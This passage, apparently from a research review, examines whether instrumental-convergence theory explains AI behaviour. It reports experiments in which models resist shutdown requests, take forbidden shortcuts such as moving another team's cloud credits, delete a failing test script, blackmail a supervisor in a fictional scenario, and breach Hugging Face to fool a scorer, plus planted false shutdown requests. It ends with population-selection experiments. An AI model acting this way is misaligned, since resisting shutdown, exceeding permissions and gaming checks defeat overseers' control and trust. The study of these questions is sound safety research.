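Suppose instead that the developer values systems that accept shutdown, restarts them, and makes two copies of each, while every other system still leaves one. After five rounds there are 192 systems that accept shutdown and 18 that avoid it. The agents are optimal and have the same goals in both cases, so the theorem holds in both. In the theorem, shutdown ends an agent's options, but the agent's lineage continues if somebody keeps the weights and runs them again.

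## 2023 to 2026: tests of single AI systems

A tester could check whether the theorems describe the AI systems people use by giving one system many unrelated jobs in the same setting, along with a chance to gather resources or avoid shutdown. If the theorems apply, the system should take that chance in most of the jobs. It should also stop when doing so no longer helps, for instance when someone cancels the job, because a system that keeps hoarding compute after that is following a habit.

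The jobs have to vary because the theorems are about how many goals lead to a behavior, and a model's resistance to shutdown during one job is evidence about only one goal. Changing the job in the prompt may not be enough, because training may have taught the model to finish whatever its user asks. Such a model has the same final goal in every job. None of the experiments below uses the whole design, but several use part of it.

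### Power in text games

Pan and colleagues released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. In it, AI agents play text-based games for points and achievements, and labels on each scene record unethical acts and gains in power. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that power here means the ability to influence the state of the game's world. It comes from physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence. The power score adds up the gains in each playthrough and averages the totals. If one playthrough brings 3 units of money and 2 of social influence, and another brings only 1 unit of money, the score is 3.

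Unlike POWER, this score measures what an agent has gained, not what it could still do. An agent may also gain money because the game's author wrote a story in which winners get rich. The goals that earn points differ from game to game, but so do the story and the routes to power, so the scores can't show that different goals lead to the same means.

### What models write about instrumental goals

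*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) examined whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model was trained first to imitate example answers, then to learn from preferred answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and code. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning.

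| Stage of training | Responses flagged, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning therefore did not steadily increase instrumental reasoning. Between the first and last rows, 13 responses lost their flag and 3 gained one. If changes in both directions were equally likely, 3 or fewer gains out of 16 changes would happen about 1% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end.

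The judging is less reliable than the table suggests, and the trend rests mostly on GPT-4o's verdicts. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of the responses at step 200. Since GPT-4o flagged 46% of those responses, a judge that flagged at random would have agreed on between 46% and 54%. The two judges agreed on 88% of the final version's responses, but a judge that never flagged anything would also have agreed with GPT-4o on 88%.

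Other kinds of training may have other effects. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. These results concern what models write about imagined situations. A model's statement that it would rather keep running does not show that it has a goal of self-preservation.

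### Requests to stop

Other tests let the model act. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

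Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, while Grok 4's was still 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only after the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted most in that case, whereas a model that aimed only to solve the problems might not have resisted, since its replacement could solve them.

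One result from Schlatter's experiment fits neither account. As *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Shutdown interrupts the maths equally in both cases, so means-end reasoning about the maths does not explain the difference.

Models may also doubt that a request is genuine. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer and sometimes sent them a security alert, with an agreed code, telling them to abandon their work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts as attempts to trick it. Some suspicion is useful in an assistant, because attackers can send false alerts.

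Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this doubt in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into 150 recorded software jobs and gave the models a way to check who had sent each request. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in every job, a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on bug fixes, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers.

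Biyani and colleagues also ran the command-line tasks without the check. In a third test, they planted false requests in files and query results that the models read during those tasks. The right response was to continue with the task.

| Model | Did not comply, with the check | Did not comply, without it | Obeyed a planted request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
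| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5's behaviour looks like caution about who is giving orders. It ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't check, obeyed one planted request, and complied with every request it could check. A tester who saw only the middle column might have thought it was one of the models most resistant to shutdown.

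Doubt about whether a request was genuine doesn't explain every failure to comply, because 61% of the failures in the developer sessions came after the model had verified the request. Some models wrote that the task came first. Kimi K3 postponed one verified shutdown, giving as its reason that its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Biyani and colleagues caution that such statements do not establish a model's underlying motive.

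In all three sets of jobs, models complied most often when the message said that the task had been cancelled. In the developer sessions they failed to comply with 0.3% of cancellations, compared with 2.7% of direct requests to stop, even though the cancellation message did not order them to stop. The means-end account predicts this, because a cancelled job gives an agent no reason to continue, but a habit of finishing open jobs would also produce it.

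The low rates are consistent with Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which allows for training that favours goals that accept shutdown. Nobody has shown that the theorem's other assumptions hold for these models. If they do, and each goal that accepts shutdown has three swapped partners, as in the earlier example, a rate of 1.4% requires training to make a goal that accepts shutdown at least 211 times as likely as each of its partners. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a large factor is plausible.

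### Extra resources and forbidden shortcuts

Azarm and colleagues mainly tested whether models would take more access or resources than their work required. Each run had ten administration tasks, and the models attempted 2,800 tasks in all. A judge model flagged 51 attempts as power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of these, or 1.4% of all attempts. The judge also scored resource gathering separately, which averaged 0.9%.

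Half of the runs included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The judge flagged 22 attempts in runs with the threat and 29 in runs without it, so the threat did not increase power-seeking. It did motivate Claude Opus 4.6 to do its assigned work better. When its score was near the threshold, the model often went back to repair failed tasks and openly gave this as its reason.

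Some of the flagged behaviour was probably confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 5.6% after correction for the judge's errors. It could see the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes started them without being asked, guessing what they required. An observer could mistake this for an attempt to expand its role.

The judge caught all 40 runs in which Azarm and colleagues had told a model to seek power, so it probably would not have missed blatant cases. Subtle cases are harder to rule out, because people checked only a sample of the attempts that the judge had passed. The tasks also had at most 25 steps each, which may have been too few for extra resources to become useful.

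Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested directly whether usefulness matters. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included taking another team's cloud credits, using an account with higher privileges and disabling shutdown controls. Every model did each task three times in each of eight situations, for 1,680 runs, and took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Six of the situations are shown here:

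| Situation | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Models took the shortcut in 17 runs when it was useful and in 1 when it was not, which is the clearest sign of means-end behaviour in any of these experiments. However, the rules allowed the shortcut in both situations, so this comparison shows only that models take permitted shortcuts when they help. The rise from 4 runs to 37 was in runs where models broke the rules. When the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits to cover a budget shortfall, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall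 and left the task unfinished.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. All ten models faced the same tasks with the same incentives and tools, so an incentive to do something useful for almost any goal didn't determine what a model did. Differences in training probably explain much of the variation between models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

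The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved far more elaborate behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

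The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon found a way to work out the codes, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers.

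This is instrumental reasoning in the ordinary sense. To get a passing score, the agents needed to know how the scorer worked, so they broke into a company to find out, although they recognised that this was outside their assignment. Some also sought resources. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, lists shared infrastructure and credentials among their reasons for joining.

The incident is weaker evidence that many different goals lead to the same means. The agents had different pieces of software to exploit, but in the theorems' terms they all had the same goal, a pass from the same scorer. Most of them ran the same internal research model. According to OpenAI, the agents were also operating under reduced safeguards.

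The agents' behaviour also does not fit a simple drive for self-preservation. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes agents that ended their own runs early to give the others information, and agents that helped their peers without any benefit to their own task. An agent that wanted only its own passing score would not do this. The agents may have adopted the group's success as their goal, which ending a run could serve, much as Bostrom's agent has less reason to survive when exact copies can carry on its work. They may equally have learned to cooperate in training or from human examples.

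Conclusions about motive depend on the agents' written reasoning and on who read it. The investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts and six days on site, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, though the cases found were small tests.

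### Rival explanations

A model may resist shutdown or seek access because it is imitating human writing, without reasoning that these actions serve its goals. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The model may have reasoned its way to blackmail, but it may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story, since the emails supplied a motive, a secret and a deadline. Imitating fiction is a less natural explanation of a cloud-credit transfer during a routine budget task, where the prompt doesn't set up a dramatic story.

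Wording explains more of the shutdown results. Clearer instructions removed nearly all the resistance in the maths experiment, and letting models check the sender removed most of it in several of the models Biyani and colleagues tested. In a follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked, but in 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy. These results suggest that the models were weighing what they thought they were allowed to do, which the theorems leave out. The behaviour could still cause harm, because people who use these systems will also give unclear instructions.

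Training can also reinforce persistence directly. If a model earned rewards for passing tests, it may keep trying to pass them by whatever route has worked before. In the *SysAdmin* experiment, GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after failing for 15 steps to configure a server. Models that needed 16 to 20 steps for a task showed power-seeking about nine times as often as those that finished within five. Grok 4 Fast gave up early on hard tasks and had no confirmed power-seeking. Either a habit of persistence or deliberate reasoning would produce this pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies and wants investigators to trace the motives to training. Tracing them could help distinguish the two explanations, because a habit should depend on which behaviour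 training rewarded.

Artificial scenarios could bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, or may act the way it thinks the tester wants. Reviewers of the *Instrumental Choices* runs found 11 in which the model clearly mentioned being tested, and it took the shortcut in only one of them. This count misses any suspicions the model didn't write down. In the Hugging Face case, the agents knew they were in a test, and this led them to attack a real company.

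### Which tests change the goal

| Test | Does the goal change? | Does the behaviour's usefulness change? |
|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI | Yes, but the story changes with it | No |
| InstrumentalEval | Yes, but the scenario changes with it | No |
| Schlatter's maths problems | No | No |
| *ShutdownMod* | Yes, across 150 software jobs | In part, since one message cancels the job |
| *SysAdmin* | Ten tasks, always in the same order | No, but half the runs add a threat |
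| *Instrumental Choices* | Seven tasks, each with its own shortcut | Yes |
| Hugging Face incident | No, all agents wanted a passing score | No |

*ShutdownMod* comes closest to varying the goal, because the same six requests interrupt many different jobs. But all of the jobs involve software and are easier to finish if the model keeps running. *Instrumental Choices* varies usefulness best, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that evidence of usefulness within a task does not establish convergence across final goals.

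A closer test would combine the two designs by giving a model very different jobs, such as writing a poem and running a warehouse, and offering the same spare compute in each. The compute would help with some jobs and be useless for others. Such a test would still vary only the goals in the prompt. To vary the goals that training instils, as Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does, researchers would have to train many copies of a model towards different goals and put them all in the same unfamiliar situation.

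## 2024 to 2026: experiments on populations, and how to tell selection from optimisation

Tests of a single AI system can't show which kinds of system would spread, because the testers don't copy some systems and drop others. Since 2024, researchers have run small populations of language-model agents in which the successful ones leave more descendants. A behaviour can become common in these populations through selection, or because agents each work out what benefits them and act on it, which is the optimisation the theorems describe. Counting the agents that behave that way can't distinguish these two causes.

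### A market whose rules the agents never learn

The clearest case so far is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, which Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues released in October 2026. Each run starts with 20 agents that answer the same arithmetic question in every round, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts, which Claude wrote as variations on one short instruction.

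Every agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the other, errors are free but each token (a short piece of text) the agent writes costs one unit. An agent whose balance falls below zero disappears. The experimenters then pick one of the five most profitable survivors at random, have Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation", and start a new agent with the result.

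Nobody tells the agents the payment rule or that they can go bankrupt. They get no feedback and have no memory, and the instruction to rewrite prompts doesn't mention the market, so an agent can't adapt by reasoning about what earns payment.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without money. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and new agents still inherited them, but behaviour no longer affected survival. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

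| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lines left, out of 20 | Final agents from the largest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

By the end, prompts in the market with fines told agents to double-check their calculations. One prompt in the market that charged for tokens began "You are a silent calculator".

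Accuracy collapsed where tokens cost money, even though no rule rewarded wrong answers. Claude usually needs to write out its working to get these sums right, and across 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The correlation was nearly as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it comes from the model and not from the market. Selection for short answers removed the working, so accuracy fell. Hoarding spread in a similar way in the earlier example, because it accompanied accuracy.

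The payment rules put the agents under strong selection pressure. With fines, an agent needs 80% accuracy to break even. One that is right 37% of the time loses 215 units a round on average, so it lasts about five rounds. Where tokens cost money, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. The final average was 160, a loss of 60 units a round, so selection would probably have shortened answers further if the experiment had continued.

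Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%. That rise was significant at the usual 5% level on its own (p = 0.039), but not after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for having run 12 tests (p = 0.117). Claude may tend to rewrite prompts in ways that produce longer and more careful answers. If so, part of the rise from 37% to 94% in the market with fines came from rewriting and not from selection. That part is probably smaller than the neutral figure suggests, because each neutral run had about 48 replacements, compared with about 19 there. The evidence for selection is strongest where tokens cost money, because selection had to work against any bias toward longer answers.

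The experiment is not evidence about resource-seeking. The traits were accuracy and token use, and the agents that had to pay for compute evolved to use less of it. An agent that hoarded machines would face the same pressure if it had to pay for the spare ones from its own budget. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one artificial task, set some parameters after a pilot, and did not let the agents trade or communicate. They compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness.

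### Surviving by wealth, through generosity

In an earlier experiment, survival did depend on holding resources. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents decided how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. The six agents with the most units survived to the next generation, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. They ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

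Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave away more over the generations in three of the five runs, and their populations became much richer. GPT-4o's agents gave less over time, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's showed no reliable improvement. In the other two Claude runs, the first generation gave 44% and 47% of their units, compared with 50% to 54% in the three runs where giving rose. Selecting the agents with the most resources therefore does not necessarily make a population greedier, because an agent can end up with more by belonging to a group that gives.

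It isn't clear how much of this was selection. The system prompt told the agents that the best-performing half would survive, so they could reason about how to do well. The experiment also had no neutral control. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, which suggests a bias in how each model rewrites advice. Vallinder and Hughes also compared survivors with the agents that dropped out, and found that selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run. They say isolating the bias would require testing new agents against a fixed population.

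### When users copy greedy settings

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues came closer to selecting for taking resources. They asked three models to write strategies for simple games under either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude, then turn them into code. In one game, players harvest a shared stock that regrows, such as a forest, and each player takes either a restrained share or twice as much.

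Suppose four players share a stock of 16. Each round, a restrained player takes 2 and a greedy one takes 4. If all four hold back, they leave 8, which regrows to 16. If one is greedy, they leave 6, which regrows to 13.5. If all four are greedy, they take everything and nothing grows back. Over 20 rounds, each player gets 40 if all four hold back and 4 if all four are greedy.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that combined one of the models with one of the attitudes. After each generation of games, every user compared earnings with one other user and might copy that user's settings. The chance of copying was 50% if both had earned the same and rose to at most 73% if the other had earned much more. Users also occasionally switched settings at random. The table shows averages from the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0% for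 the lowest total the group could earn to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

With 64 players, a greedy player still doubles its harvest but causes only a small part of the damage. With groups of four, some by chance contain only collective users, and their success gives others a reason to copy them.

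Willis and colleagues did not run a neutral control, but their design implies a baseline. Users have one of two attitudes and random switching favours neither, so copying at random would make about half of them collective on average. The share of collective users was 19% in large groups, well below that baseline, and 56% in small groups, only slightly above it. Assistants also draw their strategies from a fixed set, so they can't become greedier by learning across generations.

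This is good evidence that imitation can spread greedy settings in the simulated game, but weaker evidence about real users, who seldom know what other people's assistants earn. Willis and colleagues say that the simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and that it shows where the dynamics lead but not how long a real population would take to get there. The models also had the rules of the games and instructions to be selfish, so selection explains why selfish settings spread but not why the assistants were selfish.

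*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) selects agents by wealth. The agents share one model, differ in their prompts, and bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward. Bankrupt agents drop out, and wealthy ones serve as templates for new agents. On a mathematics test, a population of deliberately limited agents started at 15.9% and reached 43.9% on average and 57.0% in its best run. The same model working alone scored 51.9%.

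The experiment's rules made agents that gained resources spread. But an agent could get rich only by earning the task's reward or by leaving the work in a state that another agent would pay to continue. Its bid was fixed, and it could spend its wealth only on bids and rent. The experiment therefore shows that wealth accompanied usefulness under rules that blocked most other ways to get rich. It does not test what happens when agents can also gain by hoarding or taking resources.

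### Selection inside training

Two other experiments filter behaviour during training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had models write pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the message they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winners. The table gives results for a version in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. "Extra wins" is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, and the last column gives the share of messages that a checking model flagged.

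| Model | Task and harm | Extra wins, in points | Flagged messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Sales, misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Llama | Sales, misrepresentation | 5.9 | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Qwen | Elections, disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Llama | Elections, disinformation | 4.9 | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Qwen | Social media, disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Llama | Social media, disinformation | 2.4 | 7.8% to 5.5% |

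El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, but harmful content still rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm they measured. Harm and success were less closely linked than their summary suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest with almost no gain in wins, while Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

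In a separate check, people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so some of the gain carried over from simulated customers to real ones. A comparison with models trained on randomly picked messages would show how much of the harm came from the audience's choices rather than the extra training.

Some persuasive messages were also deceptive, so training on persuasive messages made both persuasion and deception more common, although the audience never approved of deception itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls a trait a "hitchhiker" if it grows in training although the reward doesn't target it, and uses the Price equation to track such traits.

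Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, used a resource as the filter. Agents worked in a sealed network of simulated computers, and only runs that ended with more usable storage than they began with went into the next version's training data. Three lines of the same small model went through 13 versions each:

| Training data for each new version | Share of storage freed, version 1 | Highest share reached | Share of storage freed, version 13 |
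|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier successful runs | 3.1% | 17.1% (version 10) | 16.6% |
| The three latest batches | 3.4% | 11.3% (version 9) | 9.0% |
| The three best earlier batches | 4.3% | 11.6% (version 10) | 5.7% |

Filtering for resource gains therefore made the models better at gaining resources, at least for a time. But the system prompt gave them the goal of finding and freeing up space for future backups, so the incentive was explicit. The three lines also didn't compete and, despite the title, none had to gain storage to survive. The line whose performance collapsed still received its next version on schedule, and its share of the population stayed at one third.

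### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a company finds that its agents hoard more compute than they did a year ago. Five tests can help to establish why:

| Test | Expected result if each agent works out what pays | Expected result if selection spreads the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the incentive from the agents | Hoarding no longer follows the incentive | Hoarding still follows the incentive over generations |
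| Remove agents at random, whatever they earn | Hoarding still appears wherever agents can see that it pays | Hoarding no longer follows the payoff |
| Follow lines of descent | Hoarding appears in many unrelated lines at about the same time | Most hoarders descend from a few early ones |
| Remove the payoff | Agents stop as soon as they notice | Hoarding declines over generations, or persists if it costs nothing |
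| Split the change with the Price equation | Most of the change is in the transmission term | Most of the change is in the selection term |

Hiding an incentive from a language model is hard because the model may infer it. Claude's training data, for example, presumably includes the fact that customers often pay by the token. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, agents in all three conditions started with nearly the same accuracy and token use, so such an inference can't explain why the conditions later diverged.

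A neutral control has to replace agents about as often as the market does, because each replacement is another chance for bias to accumulate. The control also gives a baseline for the lineage test. In Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral runs, two thirds of the founding lines disappeared by chance, so the loss of lines is evidence of selection only when it goes well beyond that. It did in the runs where tokens cost money. In eight of those ten runs, every final agent descended from the same founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

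A habit that appears in unrelated lines of agents doesn't prove that each agent reasoned its way to it. The lines may share a model, or developers may have made the same change to all of them.

Selection and optimisation differ most sharply in timing when hoarding loses its payoff. Suppose 60 of 100 agents hoard, and a change in prices makes hoarding useless. If the agents understand this, they can stop hoarding in the same round. If they hoard out of inherited habit, the mix changes only as the 40 frugal agents multiply. At 10% growth a round, with the number of hoarders constant, hoarders still make up 57.7% of the population after one round and don't fall below half until the fifth.

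Some existing results show the immediate kind of response. In the *Instrumental Choices* tests, models took permitted shortcuts almost only when these were useful, and the tests involved no successive generations. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents in a simulated world and varied how much food they needed each turn. They completed 11 or 12 trades when they needed two units per turn, 29 when they needed five and 8 when they needed seven. No game passed anything on to the next, so inheritance can't explain the differences between games. The evidence is weak, because most settings had only one game and the game in the harshest setting lasted 20 turns instead of 60, which left less time to trade.

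If the agents keep hoarding after the payoff is gone, they are probably not reasoning about the current payoff. The habit could have come from training or from selection among agents, and the company would need the lineage records to tell which.

### Splitting a change in two

The Price equation shows what those records add. Here the trait is the share of time an agent spends hoarding. In the earlier population, it starts at 100% for the 20 hoarders and zero for the 80 frugal agents. As before, only the hoarders grow in number, by a factor of 1.5, but this time the frugal agents also learn to hoard 5% of the time.

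| Line of descent | Share of agents, before and after | Time spent hoarding, before and after | Contribution to the average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarders | 20% to 27.3% | 100% to 100% | 20 to 27.3 points |
| Others | 80% to 72.7% | 0% to 5% | 0 to 3.6 points |
| All agents | 100% to 100% | 20% to 30.9% | 20 to 30.9 points |

The average rises by 10.9 points. Selection accounts for 7.3 of them, as it did when nobody learned anything. Learning accounts for the other 3.6, which is 5% of the 72.7% of agents that descend from the frugal lines:

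(0.8 × 1.0 × 0.05)/1.1 = 0.04/1.1 ≈ 0.036

The learners' starting share of 80% would give learning a contribution of 4 points, but it contributes only 3.6 because the learners grew more slowly than average. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains that the equation weights the change between each parent and its offspring by the parent's fitness.

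An observer who doesn't know the agents' lines of descent could get the split between selection and learning wrong. Suppose four of the 80 frugal agents become full-time hoarders, instead of all 80 hoarding a little. The average is again 30.9%, because 34 of the 110 agents now hoard. Someone who only counts the two kinds sees hoarders grow from 20 to 34 and might conclude that selection caused the whole rise. Someone with the family records can see that four of the 34 come from frugal lines, so the split is still 7.3 points of selection and 3.6 of learning.

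The equation's selection and transmission terms don't always match the two causes, selection and optimisation. An agent might reason that more copies of itself would serve its goal and pay for them out of its earnings. This raises its growth factor, so the change falls under the selection term even though the agent's own planning produced it. Conversely, a firm might retrain its agents to hoard because rivals with hoarding agents are taking its customers. That change falls under the transmission term even though competition caused it. The split is most useful alongside the tests that hide or remove the incentive.

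Whether a change counts as selection also depends on the unit considered. Trial-and-error learning can itself be selection, with some behaviours surviving within one agent and others disappearing. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) includes learning from consequences among its examples of selection, and warns that the equation can establish whether selection occurs but not the mechanism behind it. El and Zou's training selects among messages, for example, although only a single model changes between versions. A claim that selection caused a change should therefore name what people or markets copied and dropped.

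### Records of agents in use

*Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists the four things the Price equation needs: an earlier population, a later one, the trait's value for each member of both, and a record of which ancestor each later member comes from. For AI agents in use, these would be:

| What the equation needs | What it could mean for agents that hoard compute | Who might hold it |
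|---|---|---|
| The earlier population | Every agent running on a given date, with its model and prompt | The companies that run the agents |
| The later population | The same list some months later | The same companies |
| The trait in each agent | Compute kept after each job has finished | Cloud providers, or the companies that pay the bills |
| Lines of descent | Which prompt, model or configuration each agent came from | Developers and their customers, each for the parts they change |

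Pilgrim and colleagues had all four kinds of record because they built the population themselves. They have published their prompts, transcripts and code, so others could work out the split for accuracy or token use. None of the experiments described here used records of agents in ordinary use. The family trees of models on Hugging Face cover only part of the last row. It is unclear whether any organisation holds all four for the same agents in ordinary use, though a large company that builds its own agents and runs them on its own machines is the most likely to.

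Such a company could calculate the split from its records, but it would have to intervene to find the cause. It could keep a small random sample of agent versions running whatever their results, as a neutral control. It could also change the price some agents pay for spare machines without telling them, then see whether behaviour changes in the next generation or only in agents that learn of the change.
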